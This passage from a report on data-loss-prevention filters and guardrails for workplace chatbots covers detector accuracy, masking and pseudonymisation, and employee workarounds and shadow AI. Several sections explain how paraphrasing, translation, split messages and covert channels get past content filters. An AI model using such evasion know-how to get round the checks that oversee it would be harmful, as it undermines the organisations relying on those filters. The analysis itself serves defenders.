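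Qwen's fall on card numbers is less serious than it looks because the model often found the number but called it a Social Security number, which this test counts as a miss. It also often included a city in a longer address instead of listing it as a separate location. A guardrail that masks everything the model finds would still have hidden both. The true exposure in the test must therefore be lower than Qwen's overall miss rate of 21.3%, which Zafar and Nowaczyk treat as a measure of exposed data. The model's 14 unreadable answers are more serious because they contained no usable detections, though a guardrail could notice them and stop the prompt.

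The messy examples also come from only 56 templates, and software invented many of the city names. Real place names would probably be easier to detect. The test is still good evidence that ordinary messy text can lower recall, because most of its examples resemble what people type when they aren't thinking about a filter.

The usual remedy is normalisation, which converts the text into a standard form before the detectors scan it. Software can remove odd spacing, replace look-alike characters and turn number words back into digits. This should recover most of the sensitive text that pattern rules and exact matching would otherwise miss, as long as the developers anticipated the change.

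Normalisation can create false alarms too. Suppose a spreadsheet row has 40 digits spread across several columns. If software removes the spaces and searches every run of 16 digits, it checks 25 runs, each with about a one in ten chance of passing the Luhn check. The row would produce 2.5 false matches on average. Checking for valid card prefixes would remove many of them. It also helps to run the detectors on both the original and the normalised text, and to require stronger evidence when only the normalised version matches.

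### Text in other languages

Translation leaves most card numbers and email addresses unchanged, so the patterns still work, but the keywords near them may no longer match. A rule that requires the word "passport" next to a number will fail on a German sentence unless someone has added "Reisepass" to its list. Fingerprinting can match almost nothing except names and numbers, because the translated document no longer shares sequences of words with the original.

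How well a classifier detects sensitive text in different forms depends largely on its training. On the synthetic PII-Masking-300k benchmark, the Privacy Filter had similar recall in six European languages, from 0.937 in Dutch to 0.969 in French. OpenAI then generated similar texts in 13 other languages, most of which were rare or absent in the filter's synthetic training data. Recall on these texts ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

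A second test used short sentences with a clue before the personal data. The filter's recall was 0.956 in English and ranged from 0.715 (Turkish) to 0.821 in 11 other languages, so it missed about 4% of the personal data in English and 28% in Turkish.

That gap may be overstated. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI gives recall of 0.863 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples, and it doesn't explain why the two figures differ. If 0.863 is the right figure, English was ahead by 4 to 15 percentage points instead of 14 to 24. Recall is higher in English either way, so a multinational company shouldn't assume that a detector it tested on English text will work as well on Turkish text.

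People also mix languages within a sentence. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's study, each of the three detectors scored about three F1 points lower on mixed-language text than on messy text overall. The loss is fairly small, but the examples mixed only a few foreign words into mostly English sentences.

A company can train the detector on more languages or translate each text before checking it. Translation adds delay and can garble names. If an outside service does the translating, the company discloses the text to that service before checking whether it may be shared.

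### Paraphrases and summaries

Paraphrasing weakens fingerprinting the most, because fingerprinting depends on shared wording. Shapira and colleagues measured this effect in their 2013 study, which proposed skipping and sorting words. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen confidential text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

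| Text | Ordinary fingerprints | Extended fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, partial or lightly edited copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short passage with software-chosen synonyms | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Passage rewritten by people | 0.92 | 0.99 |

These are the best results for each method. Ordinary fingerprints reached an AUC of 0.92 on human rewrites only with two-word sequences. With four-word sequences, which produce fewer coincidental matches, the AUC was 0.78.

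The extended method recovered most of the loss, but its best version stored about 46 times as many hashes and ran eight times more slowly. It still processed around 110,000 characters a second on an ordinary PC of the time, so the delay for a typical prompt would be tiny. More importantly, Shapira and colleagues tried about 3,000 combinations of settings in each scenario and reported the most interesting ones, so a company that had to choose its settings in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

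The people in that study were paid to reword passages from books and may have kept many of the original words. Language models can change much more. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, had three language models paraphrase paragraphs from scientific papers and inserted the results into other papers. They then ran a detector from 2012 that looks for overlapping sequences of words, much as fingerprinting does. It found 8% of the plagiarised text, compared with 35% in an older collection.

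Plagiarism isn't the same as a data leak, and the two collections differ in other ways, so the language models may not account for the whole drop. But a fingerprinting tool faces essentially the same task when an employee pastes in an AI-written summary of a confidential memo. *PlagBench (2024)* notes that paraphrases and summaries are harder to identify than copies because they share less wording with the source.

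Paraphrased text can also be harder to detect when it is short, as many prompts are. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection (2026)* describes tests of two commercial plagiarism checkers, Turnitin and PlagScan, on text that software had paraphrased. In some tests, the average reported overlap was only 1% to 3%. Both checkers were more likely to catch longer passages.

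A company can compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model converts a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The best such model in the study by Greiner-Petter and colleagues found 82% of the plagiarised text, with a precision of 58%.

That precision would be much lower in an office. The dataset was designed so that roughly 40% of its paragraphs were plagiarised, so recall of 82% and precision of 58% imply that the detector also flagged about 40% of the genuine text. If it flagged text at the same rates in an office where only 1% of text was confidential, about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

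This estimate is too pessimistic for most office text, because the researchers chose pairs of papers on similar subjects. It is more realistic for a team that works on one confidential project and often writes harmless emails about the same subject. Two of the other embedding models had this difficulty, and flagged plagiarised paragraphs less often than genuine paragraphs that a language model had reworded.

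Paraphrasing affects personal data less as long as the name or number remains. A token classifier can find "Priya Raman" in a summary as easily as in the original letter. If the summary calls her "the customer whose Visa card failed on Tuesday", the classifier has no name to label, although a colleague may know who she is. A language model with a written policy is more likely to catch this, since it can judge the description itself.

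### Values far from their explanation

A text can also become harder to check when its related parts are separated. The Privacy Filter's trouble with the "marigold" code word, described earlier, is one example. The same OpenAI test included a national identity number that the user gave only after a long stretch of unrelated chat.

Few employees will invent a code word for an account number, but chatbot users often send a value and its explanation in separate messages. Someone might write "I'll send you the customer's account details next", discuss the layout of a letter for ten messages, and then paste in an unlabeled number. A guardrail that checks only the latest message would miss the explanation. Checking the whole conversation each time would take more computation, and the Privacy Filter still couldn't connect passages that are too far apart.

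Normalisation doesn't help with this because nothing is wrong with the format. The guardrail could keep a short record of what the user has said they will send, or use a model that can consider the whole conversation at once. Email DLP has a milder version of the problem, since a reply often includes the earlier messages below it.

### When the chatbot reads better than the filter

Email recipients have always been able to understand text that a DLP system couldn't. They can read a scanned page or a number written in words, and they can translate a letter. Language models change this in two ways.

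With a language model, an employee can reword a confidential report in seconds, a job that once took an afternoon. Most people who do this just want a shorter or clearer document, but the new version shares less wording with the original, so a fingerprint is less likely to match it. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) gives this loss of shared wording as a reason why matching copied paragraphs to their sources is becoming less useful in plagiarism detection. A chatbot connected to company files may also reword them without being asked, because it answers in its own words. Fingerprinting is therefore likely to be weaker on a chatbot's answers than on files that employees attach to emails.

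The chatbot also often interprets text better than the filter in front of it. Guardrail developers use small models to keep delays and costs down, while the main model may be hundreds of times larger. Even small models vary a lot in how well they interpret text. On text with typos, the language model tested by Zafar and Nowaczyk had an F1 of 0.869, against 0.659 for Presidio and 0.522 for SpaCy, a conventional named-entity model. A large chatbot should be able to recover still more, so it may use personal data that the filter missed.

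A company could put an equally capable model in the filter. This would help with most accidental changes, but it would take more computing power and time, and someone determined to get past the filter might still succeed. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient outside filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof concerns prompts designed to produce harmful content. It rules out a general guarantee that an outside filter will work with any model, but it doesn't show that every real chatbot has this weakness.

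### The confinement problem

Stopping every leak was hard long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if a dishonest program can't store data, write to the owner's files or send messages, it could encode some of the customer's data in the amount of the bill, which the owner needs to receive.

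Lampson estimates that restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To remove it entirely, the customer would have to determine what goes on the bill. The program could also signal by affecting the computer's speed, which another program could observe. Blocking such indirect channels can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggests limiting how much information they can carry, which takes fewer.

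The same reasoning applies to a person or a model trying to get information past a filter. Any message that is allowed to vary can carry information in its variations, and a prompt can vary far more than a bill. To block this, the filter would have to rule out every meaning the sender and recipient might have agreed on, which it can't do by inspecting the text alone.

Limits on the size and number of messages are a reasonable defence against the theft of a whole database, but a poor one against the theft of a single password or the name of a merger partner. A US Social Security number has a billion possible values, which is about 30 bits, so even a tightly restricted bill could leak one. Leaking a table of a million card numbers would take more than a million such bills.

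Lampson also points out that a customer who gets a wrong result has evidence of the fault, while a leak usually leaves no sign. Similarly, a company using DLP or guardrails sees the alerts and hears complaints about the false ones, but it may never learn about a paraphrase that got through.

### Why an imperfect filter can still help

The standard reply is that most data loss is accidental, so a filter that a thief can get around may still prevent most incidents. Shu and colleagues lend this some support by describing files and messages left unencrypted through human error as one of the leading causes of data loss, but that doesn't show what share of incidents are accidental. Shapira and colleagues cite a Verizon study in which insiders caused 48% of breaches in 2010, but insiders can leak data by mistake or on purpose, so that figure doesn't show the accidental share either.

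Tests of company defences also give some support. *Can Your Security Stack Handle AI?* (Roth, 2025) tested DLP, access controls, logging and monitoring against five kinds of AI risk. These defences gave strong protection against data leakage but had serious gaps against social engineering, which manipulates people into unsafe actions.

Even if most leaks are accidents, they may not cause most of the harm. Suppose 95 of 100 leaks are accidents that each expose one record, and five are thefts of 1,000 records each. A filter that stops 90% of the accidents and 20% of the thefts would prevent about 87% of the leaks but only 21% of the exposed records. That filter could suit a company worried mainly about embarrassing mistakes, but one that holds a valuable customer database should also restrict who can copy the data and where their devices can send it. *When DLP Falls Short* (Gullickson, 2026)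 similarly recommends combining content-aware checks with network controls that work regardless of the application.

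## What do employees do when the tool gets in their way?

When a filter blocks an email or a prompt, the employee can take out the sensitive details, ask for an exception, give up on the task, or get it done another way. This last option, a workaround, can send the data somewhere with weaker protection than the channel the company was guarding. Researchers studied security workarounds long before companies used chatbots. Their explanation seems to apply to guardrails with few changes, but there is much less evidence on AI tools.

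### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The interviews suggested that people weigh the burden of following a rule against the benefit to them, counting both the burdens they have already borne and those they expect. In this account, employees accept extra effort up to a threshold, then comply less. The "budget" is the effort they are willing to make, and Beautement and colleagues advise companies to use it where compliance matters most.

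If employees have a single limit on the effort they will put into all of a company's security measures, a guardrail that is reasonable on its own can still push them past it. Suppose an employee will tolerate 30 minutes of security chores a month, and passwords and slow remote connections already take 20. A guardrail that takes another 13 minutes brings the total to 33.

False alarms make this worse. The hypothetical detector from the earlier sections gives an average user about 13 alerts, nine of them false. If each alert takes a minute to handle, the employee spends nine minutes on harmless text and may have no patience left for the four correct alerts.

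Seventeen interviews can suggest how people make these decisions, but they can't establish how large the budget is or whether there is a sharp threshold. People may also explain their own rule-breaking more generously than an observer would.

### Shadow security

A much larger interview study looked at what employees do once a rule costs too much. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with staff of one multinational in the US and the UK. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies and did not press people to confess to breaking them. Many participants described workarounds anyway:

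| Obstacle | Participants who mentioned it | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocked the task | 53 | Asking a sender to change a file's extension so that it gets through |
| Following the rule slowed the work | 47 | Using an unencrypted memory stick |
| IT support was slow | 38 | Logging in with a colleague's account |
| There were too many passwords | 37 | Writing them down |

All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it, so ignorance doesn't explain most of this behavior. One participant described a new colleague who waited about four months for access to the systems, got it when he was about to leave, and used other people's logins in the meantime.

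The file extension example is the closest to DLP. The company's systems blocked documents that staff needed from outside, and 43 participants said they had used unofficial methods in similar situations. The employee who described renaming files called it "the first trick that was taught to me". Once one employee has found a workaround, new colleagues can learn it quickly.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the protections that employees devise to replace the official ones. The person with the unencrypted memory stick, for example, deleted the files after copying them across. This is better than nothing, but deleted files can often be recovered. The chatbot equivalent might be an employee who removes a customer's name from a complaint, pastes the rest into a personal account, and doesn't notice that the account number is still there.

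The percentages probably don't apply to other companies. The participants were among the first 120 people to answer a notice in the company newsletter, and employees with a grievance about security may have been quicker to reply. But some participants presumably didn't mention their workarounds. The study is better evidence of how workarounds arise than of how common they are.

Employees also work around security for reasons other than effort. Blythe, Koppel and Smith argued in 2013 that well-meaning users circumvent security. *Mismorphism*, a later paper from the same group, collected many such incidents and traced them to mismatches between how different people understand the same situation. A policy might define a customer's name in a prompt as a disclosure to an outside company, while the employee thinks of the prompt as a draft letter to that customer. A faster guardrail would help an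 employee who finds the rule tedious, but it would do little for one who thinks the rule is about something else.

### Overrides and justification boxes

Some DLP products, including Microsoft's, can let the sender override a block by giving a reason. The compliance budget suggests this should reduce workarounds, because typing a few words usually takes less effort than moving the task to a phone. The company also keeps a record, and the data stays in a channel it has chosen.

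The weakness of overrides is that they are just as easy for employees who haven't thought about the warning. "Needed for work" is a truthful reason for almost any prompt, so a reviewer may learn little from it.

The override rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose a guardrail gives 100 warnings, of which 68 are false, as in the earlier invented example, and employees override 80. Even if they overrode all 68 false warnings, they must also have overridden 12 of the 32 correct ones, and they may have overridden all 32. The company would have to read a sample of the overridden prompts to estimate how many of those warnings were correct.

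Reading the sample would also help managers learn where a rule doesn't fit employees' jobs. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, eight participants thought the security concerns they had reported went unnoticed, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve matters. The company had no effective channel for such feedback, and managers can easily mistake a lack of complaints for a sign that a policy works. A justification box at least gives employees a place to report these problems, although they will presumably stop doing so if nobody acts on their reports.

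### Personal accounts and unapproved tools

Surveys leave little doubt that shadow AI is common. BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to stop data theft, commissioned a survey of 2,000 employees in the UK and the US, and 49% said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. Smith (2026), in *Blackfog*, reports that about 34% in the same survey used free versions of tools their employer had approved. A blocklist of unapproved services wouldn't stop those employees, because they are using an approved service through the wrong account.

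Employees put sensitive data into many of these tools. Tenable's *Security for AI* cites a survey by CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance in which 43% of respondents admitted to sharing sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. The Dutch data protection authority has warned of a growing number of breach reports involving chatbots at work, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. The Dutch IT news site Computable describes one in which a telecoms employee entered a file containing customers' addresses into a chatbot. The authority finds that staff often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules.

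None of this shows that a filter drove people away from an approved tool. Someone may use a personal account because the employer offers no chatbot, because the approved one is worse, or because they have never heard of the policy. Uniserver's *Helft van de Gemeentemedewerkers Gebruikt AI op eigen Initiatief* (2025) illustrates this. In its survey of IT decision-makers in Dutch municipalities, an estimated 55% of civil servants used AI on their own initiative, and only about half of the municipalities had an AI policy. Where there is no policy, there is nothing to work around. (Uniserver sells private cloud and AI services to this market, and the figure comes from IT managers, who may not know what their colleagues do.)

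The largest counts come from companies that inspect network traffic. Zscaler, which sells such inspection, analysed 989.3 billion AI transactions that passed through its cloud in 2025. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, June 2026) reported that transfers of company data to AI tools had grown by 93% in a year. Zscaler also counted over 410 million DLP policy violations involving ChatGPT, up 99%.

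These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The 93% appears to cover company data in general, not just the sensitive data mentioned in the headline. A violation is a match with a policy, so the 410 million include false alarms, repeated attempts by the same person, and probably attempts that a filter blocked. The two growth rates are also nearly the same. If ChatGPT traffic grew as fast as the total, violations per unit of data rose by only about 3%, so most of the increase would come from heavier use of AI rather than more careless use.

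Grammarly, a writing assistant, accounted for 38% of the transfers, and ChatGPT for 21%. A writing assistant can process text as someone types it, so the employee may never decide to send anything. It would be odd to call such transfers workarounds, and a warning that appears when someone pastes text would miss them.

### Eindhoven

In the autumn of 2025, the council of Eindhoven in the Netherlands checked a sample of its outgoing traffic and found that staff had uploaded personal data to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. Most of the data came from departments that provide care and support to residents. The files included CVs, internal reports and documents under the Dutch Youth Act, which covers help for children and families. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises reports of the case by the Dutch broadcasters Omroep Brabant and NOS.

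The council reported the breach to the data protection authority on 23 October 2025 and banned public AI websites the same day. At first it said it couldn't establish how much staff had uploaded. In June 2026, NOS reported that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in one month. The council had asked OpenAI to delete the files, but OpenAI had not confirmed doing so.

Lintermans reports in *Privacy and LLMs* that the sample covered 30 days, so the number of documents from earlier months is unknown. After the ban, staff could still use Microsoft's Copilot inside the municipality's secured environment.

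The uploads came before the ban, so the staff had no block to get around. People sometimes cite cases like this as evidence that employees evade controls, but this one doesn't show that. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice. If that is right, a simple warning on those websites might have worked quite well.

The period from 23 October onward is more interesting for the workaround theory. Checking outgoing traffic can confirm that council computers no longer send files to ChatGPT, but not whether a care worker with a long report to summarise now uses Copilot, writes the summary by hand, or photographs the pages with a phone.

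### Leaks through approved tools

A November 2026 survey commissioned by BlackFog covered 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that 47% had experienced an exposure of sensitive data through AI tools, and that 77% of the organisations with an incident said a company-approved tool was involved. These findings seem to contradict the idea that shadow AI is the main problem.

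That is about 145 of the 400 organisations. The 77% refers to organisations, not incidents, although *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) describes it as a percentage of incidents. A company with nine leaks through personal accounts and one through its approved chatbot would still count towards the 77%. Respondents may also have counted leaks through free accounts as leaks through an approved tool, since both have the same brand name.

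Companies are also more likely to notice a leak in a tool that they monitor. Suppose a company has 100 leaks through its approved chatbot and 100 through personal accounts, and it detects 60 of the first group but only 18 of the second. Of the 78 leaks it knows about, 77% came through the approved tool, although the true share is half. A survey of known incidents can therefore produce BlackFog's number even when approved tools cause no more leaks than the others. The detection figures here were chosen to match that number and are not evidence of the real rates.

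Detection is probably a serious problem in these companies. Coker reports that fewer than half of respondents (48%) could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. Only 54% could block or restrict unapproved tools, while 32% could detect them but not consistently stop them.

Even so, the survey is good evidence that data leaks through at least some approved tools, so the risk isn't limited to employees who work around them. One likely reason is that many companies never put a filter on these tools. In the same survey, 98% of organisations had an AI usage policy, but 35% had a written list of what employees must not enter into prompts and no technical means of enforcing it. An employee at one of those companies could paste a customer list into the approved chatbot without bypassing any control.

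BlackFog stressed the danger of unapproved tools in its January survey and of approved tools in its November survey. The findings can both be true, since BlackFog asked employees what they used in the first survey and asked security managers about incidents in the second. They also both suit BlackFog, whose product is meant to stop data from leaving by any route.

### What monitoring can't count

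A company usually judges a guardrail by its own records. Suppose the gateway logs 1,000 sensitive prompts in the month before a new filter and 400 in a month some time after it. The missing 600 could have several explanations:

- employees now remove the sensitive details
- employees no longer use the chatbot for those tasks
- employees reword the details so that the detector misses them
- employees send the same text from a personal account or a phone

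The gateway's records look the same in every case, and analysing them more carefully won't help, because they don't contain the information needed to tell a success from a failure. Zscaler's 989.3 billion transactions have the same limit, since they include only traffic that passed through Zscaler's cloud.

Browser software like Akamai's and Harmonic's recovers part of the missing data, but it doesn't record what employees type into their own phones on a mobile connection. The most similar older workaround appears in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, where one participant carried two company laptops, one locked down and one not, because neither allowed all of the work.

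Email DLP also misses data that employees send from private email or copy to a memory stick. Switching to another chatbot may be easier, though, because someone who wants a paragraph rewritten only needs a competent answer, and several free services can give one without anyone else noticing. An email has to reach a particular person, who might wonder why a supplier's contract is coming from a private address.

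The size of the text probably matters as well. Retyping a 300-word letter at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes, but photographing it takes a few seconds, and many chatbots can read the photograph. Photographing a spreadsheet with 20,000 customers isn't practical. So a company that blocks personal accounts on its own computers should expect the remaining workarounds to involve mostly short texts, which are less of a concern if it mainly fears losing a whole database.

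When an employee moves text elsewhere, the harm depends on where it ends up. Illingworth compares the providers' published terms. OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on content from business accounts. Google's human reviewers read some chats from the personal Gemini app, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years. Anthropic can keep data from personal accounts for up to five years if the user has allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. An employer also can't search or delete the contents of an employee's personal account.

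Suppose a sensitive prompt does three times as much expected harm in a personal account as in the approved tool. If 150 of the 600 missing prompts moved to personal accounts and the rest disappeared, the harm from the 600 would fall by a quarter. If 200 moved, the harm would stay the same, and if 300 moved, it would rise by 50%. In general, when a moved prompt does $k$ times the harm, the filter reduces harm only if fewer than $1/k$ of the missing prompts have moved. A company can make a rough guess at $k$ from the providers' terms, but it can't determine from its own records how many prompts moved.

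### Bans, warnings and approved alternatives

A ban is the easiest response to enforce on the company's own network, and it was a sensible emergency measure for Eindhoven. With a good blocklist, it stops almost all accidental uploads from work computers, but it doesn't address why people wanted the tool. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that rigid technical controls may prevent workarounds from developing, but warn that such controls can alienate staff and make them more resistant to other rules.

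Warnings at the moment of pasting are better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping employees who knowingly take a shortcut. Smith reports that 86% of the employees in BlackFog's January survey used AI for work at least weekly, so a badly tuned warning would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

An approved alternative makes the rule easier to follow rather than harder or riskier to break. The interviews give this some support. Nineteen participants in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues said they had behaved securely because it took little effort or was part of something they had to do anyway. One worked in a new office with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight, so the clear-desk rule needed little enforcement. A chatbot that employees open with their normal work login, under a contract that protects the data, could have a similar effect.

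Harmonic's customer with 15 coding tools, described earlier, also got good results after approving one of them, but it added detection at the same time, so the results can't be credited to the approved tool alone. Approval isn't always enough, as the 34% of employees on free versions of approved tools show. Perhaps the company bought too few licences, or the paid version was slower to get or had more restrictions.

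A fourth option is to let users remove details themselves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues built Rescriber, a browser extension in which a language model marks personal details in a prompt before the user sends it. The user can then keep each detail, replace it with a placeholder or make it more general, for example by changing a street address to a city. In a study with 12 participants, the tool helped people disclose less. Their trust in it depended on how completely and consistently it found personal details.

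This design fits the older research well. The person who knows what the task requires makes the decision, and removing a detail takes a click instead of a rewrite. But the study tested a new tool on 12 people, and employees using it for the hundredth time at the end of the day may behave differently. Each decision also still uses some of their compliance budget. The design relies on the user's judgement, so it is unsuitable against theft and weak where employees don't know which details matter to the company. It would make sense to let users decide whether to remove names and addresses, but to block passwords and access keys outright, since a chatbot almost never needs them.

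The evidence is too uneven to rank these responses with much confidence. An approved alternative with a filter looks like the best choice for most companies, because the alternative gives employees a reason to keep using approved tools, and the November survey suggests that those tools need a filter too. This conclusion is based mostly on interviews about older technology and on a plausible mechanism.

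### Does stricter filtering cause shadow AI?

The interviews show that security measures can cause workarounds. Many participants said explicitly that a rule had blocked or slowed their work and that they had found another way. It is reasonable to expect the same of a strict prompt filter, but the AI surveys and traffic counts don't test this. They show that companies have filters and that employees use unapproved tools, but none compares similar groups of employees under stricter and looser filtering.

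A simple comparison between companies could also mislead. A company that discovers a lot of shadow AI has a reason to tighten its controls, as Eindhoven did, so strict controls and high shadow use could go together even if the controls had no effect on employees. The opposite error is also possible, because a company that invests heavily in security might have both a strict filter and a good approved chatbot, and the chatbot could keep shadow use low despite the filter.

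A large employer could settle much of this by randomly assigning teams to a stricter or looser filter on the same approved chatbot, then measuring how many people in each group used personal accounts. If 20% did so under the looser filter and 25% under the stricter one, the employer would need about 1,100 employees in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It would need somewhat more because colleagues copy one another's habits. Browser software could count personal accounts used on work computers. For phones, the employer would have to rely on an anonymous survey, and employees would have to believe it was anonymous.

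## What does blocking, masking or replacing text do to the task?

Once a detector flags part of a prompt, the filter can respond in five main ways. They differ in how much the provider learns and in what happens when the detector is wrong.

| Action | What the provider receives | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The full prompt | A reviewer's time |
| Warn | Whatever the user decides to send | An interruption |
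| Block | Nothing | The task stops until the user rewrites the prompt |
| Mask | The prompt with gaps in it | Possibly a worse answer |
| Replace and restore | The prompt with stand-ins | Possibly a wrong answer that looks right |

DLP has relied mainly on logging, warning and blocking, because an email usually goes to someone who needs the real data. A payroll provider can't pay anyone using a fake account number, and giving it a list matching the fake numbers to the real ones would disclose the data anyway. The company has no reason to replace data the provider is entitled to see, and it should block the email if the provider isn't entitled to see the data.

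A chatbot can often do its job without the real details. For example, it can write a polite letter about a failed payment without knowing the customer's name. The answer comes back within seconds through the same software that replaced the details, which can restore them before the user sees the answer. The list that links stand-ins to real values never has to leave the company.

### One prompt, masked and pseudonymised

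Suppose a bank employee sends this invented prompt:

> Elena Marsh (born 3 June 1961, account 40718826) wants to open a Senior Saver account on 1 March 2027. Customers must be at least 65. Write her a letter saying whether she qualifies.

She will be 65 on that date, so the answer is yes. If the filter masks her details, the model receives this:

> [NAME] (born [DATE], account [ACCOUNT]) wants to open a Senior Saver account on 1 March 2027. Customers must be at least 65. Write her a letter saying whether she qualifies.

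The model can't work out her age. A good model will point this out, or write two versions of the letter and let the employee choose. Sasidharan and colleagues use a similar example, in which a model can't apply an age-based rule to a masked date, to argue for pseudonymisation in some cases.

If the filter pseudonymises the details, the model receives realistic stand-ins:

> Nora Whitlock (born 19 September 1974, account 58230417) wants to open a Senior Saver account on 1 March 2027. Customers must be at least 65. Write her a letter saying whether she qualifies.

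The model now calculates an age of 52 and writes a refusal. The filter restores the real name, and the employee gets a well-written letter telling Elena Marsh that she is too young. This is worse than the masked version because nothing in the letter shows that the model used a false date. A stand-in with the right format is enough only when the model can copy the value without reasoning about it.

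The filter could instead move every date in the prompt by the same amount. If it moves both dates back 200 days, the customer was born on 15 November 1960 and wants the account on 13 August 2026, so she is still 65. This fails if the rule mentions a fixed date that the filter doesn't move, or if the model compares the birth date with today's. The filter could also replace the birth date with "aged 65 on the opening date", which tells the provider much less than the date. But it would have to understand the task well enough to know which fact matters.

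Restoring the values can also go wrong. If the model writes "Dear Ms Whitlock", software that searches for "Nora Whitlock" won't find it, and the letter may go out with the wrong name. *LLM-Redactor* reduces this risk by using numbered labels in unusual brackets, which the model has little reason to rephrase. It gives repeated values the same label, so the model can tell that two mentions refer to one person. It keeps the list of real values only in memory, so if the program crashes, nobody can restore the answer. That seems the right choice, since a saved list would be a new collection of the data the filter is meant to protect.

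### PayPal's gateway

PayPal's gateway is the main published example of a company using these actions on its own traffic. Each use case has its own policy because use cases differ in how sensitive their data is and how many false alarms they can tolerate. An application switches the checks on through its settings and a flag in each request. This avoids running checks on work that doesn't need them, but an application could go unprotected if users paste in more sensitive material than its owners expected.

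When a policy calls for pseudonymisation, the gateway keeps the original values until the request is finished. It also has to process the answer, which it otherwise passes through without waiting for an outside check. Chatbots normally send answers in small pieces, so a pseudonym could be split across two pieces, and the gateway presumably has to hold back some text to catch this.

Sasidharan and colleagues found that the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests, at up to about 2,260 requests a second. These figures cover the basic steps of identifying the caller, choosing the model, supplying credentials and rewriting the request. They don't include the time needed to detect sensitive data or restore the original values.

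The paper also gives no precision or recall for the detector, though it does note that accuracy varies by type of data. It doesn't report how many prompts the gateway blocks or how masking affects the answers. It is good evidence that a large company can build all these actions into one gateway and run it at scale, but it doesn't show how well they protect PayPal's data or how much they interfere with users' tasks.

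### Leakage and usefulness in four kinds of work

*LLM-Redactor* does measure leakage, though on synthetic prompts. It covers eight techniques:

- answering on a small model on the user's own machine
- replacing sensitive passages with labels and restoring them later
- having a local model rephrase the prompt
- running the main model inside protected hardware that its operator can't look into
- running the first layers of a model locally and the rest elsewhere
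- computing on encrypted text
- dividing the computation among several servers, none of which sees the whole text
- randomly swapping some words for similar ones

The researchers fully tested only local answers, labels, rephrasing and word swaps. They simulated split models, encrypted computation and divided computation. For protected hardware, they built only the software that checks the hardware's identity. Computing on encrypted text is currently 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal for all but small models, so it isn't realistic for a chatbot.

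The table shows the share of marked passages that leaked. A passage counts as leaked if at least four consecutive characters of it remained. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the labelled prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Labels only | Labels and rephrasing | Labels, rephrasing and local answers | Judge preferred the original |
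|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with personal data | 500 | 15% | 14% | 0.6% | 78% |
| Configuration files with secrets | 300 | 32% | 32% | 6.4% | 80% |
| Prose that identifies without naming | 200 | 95% | 94% | 44% | Not tested |
| Company code | 300 | 59% | 56% | 31% | Not tested |

The fall to 0.6% for personal data comes mostly from not sending the prompts. The local model answered 94% of them, so they never left the machine. It answered 75% of the prompts with secrets, 54% of those that identify someone without naming them, and 38% of those with code. If it answered the same prompts in each test, then about 10% of the marked passages of personal data in the prompts that were sent still leaked despite labels and rephrasing. The equivalent figures are 26% for secrets, 93% for unnamed people and 52% for code.

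Using a local model would be a good solution if its answers were good enough, but nobody checked whether they were. The model had about three billion parameters, and the researchers accept that it can't match the best cloud models on complex tasks. It handled so many of the personal data prompts because they came from simple templates, and real work would probably include fewer easy prompts.

The usefulness test covered 50 prompts with personal data and 50 with secrets. If labels made no difference, the judge would have preferred each version about half the time, so a preference of 78% or 80% suggests a real loss. *LLM-Redactor* describes the loss as modest, which may be right, because a judge can consistently prefer an answer that is only slightly better. The description of the test doesn't mention restoring the real values before the comparison. If the judge saw labels that a user would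 never see, the test overstates the loss. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and a larger one would probably handle the labels better.

Code leaked heavily because the marked passages included internal function names, database structures and project names, which ordinary detectors don't look for. They don't look for employee numbers either, but adding a single pattern for the format cut employee-number leakage from 80% to zero. A company can easily add patterns for its own number formats, but function names have no common format, so one pattern won't cover them.

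Labels added 14 to 28 milliseconds for a typical prompt, while labels with rephrasing took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Rephrasing hardly reduced leakage, so it doesn't seem worth the wait.

### People identified without their names

One of the test prompts describes "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". A filter can replace "Acme Corp" with a label, but anyone who knows the industry may still recognise the couple.

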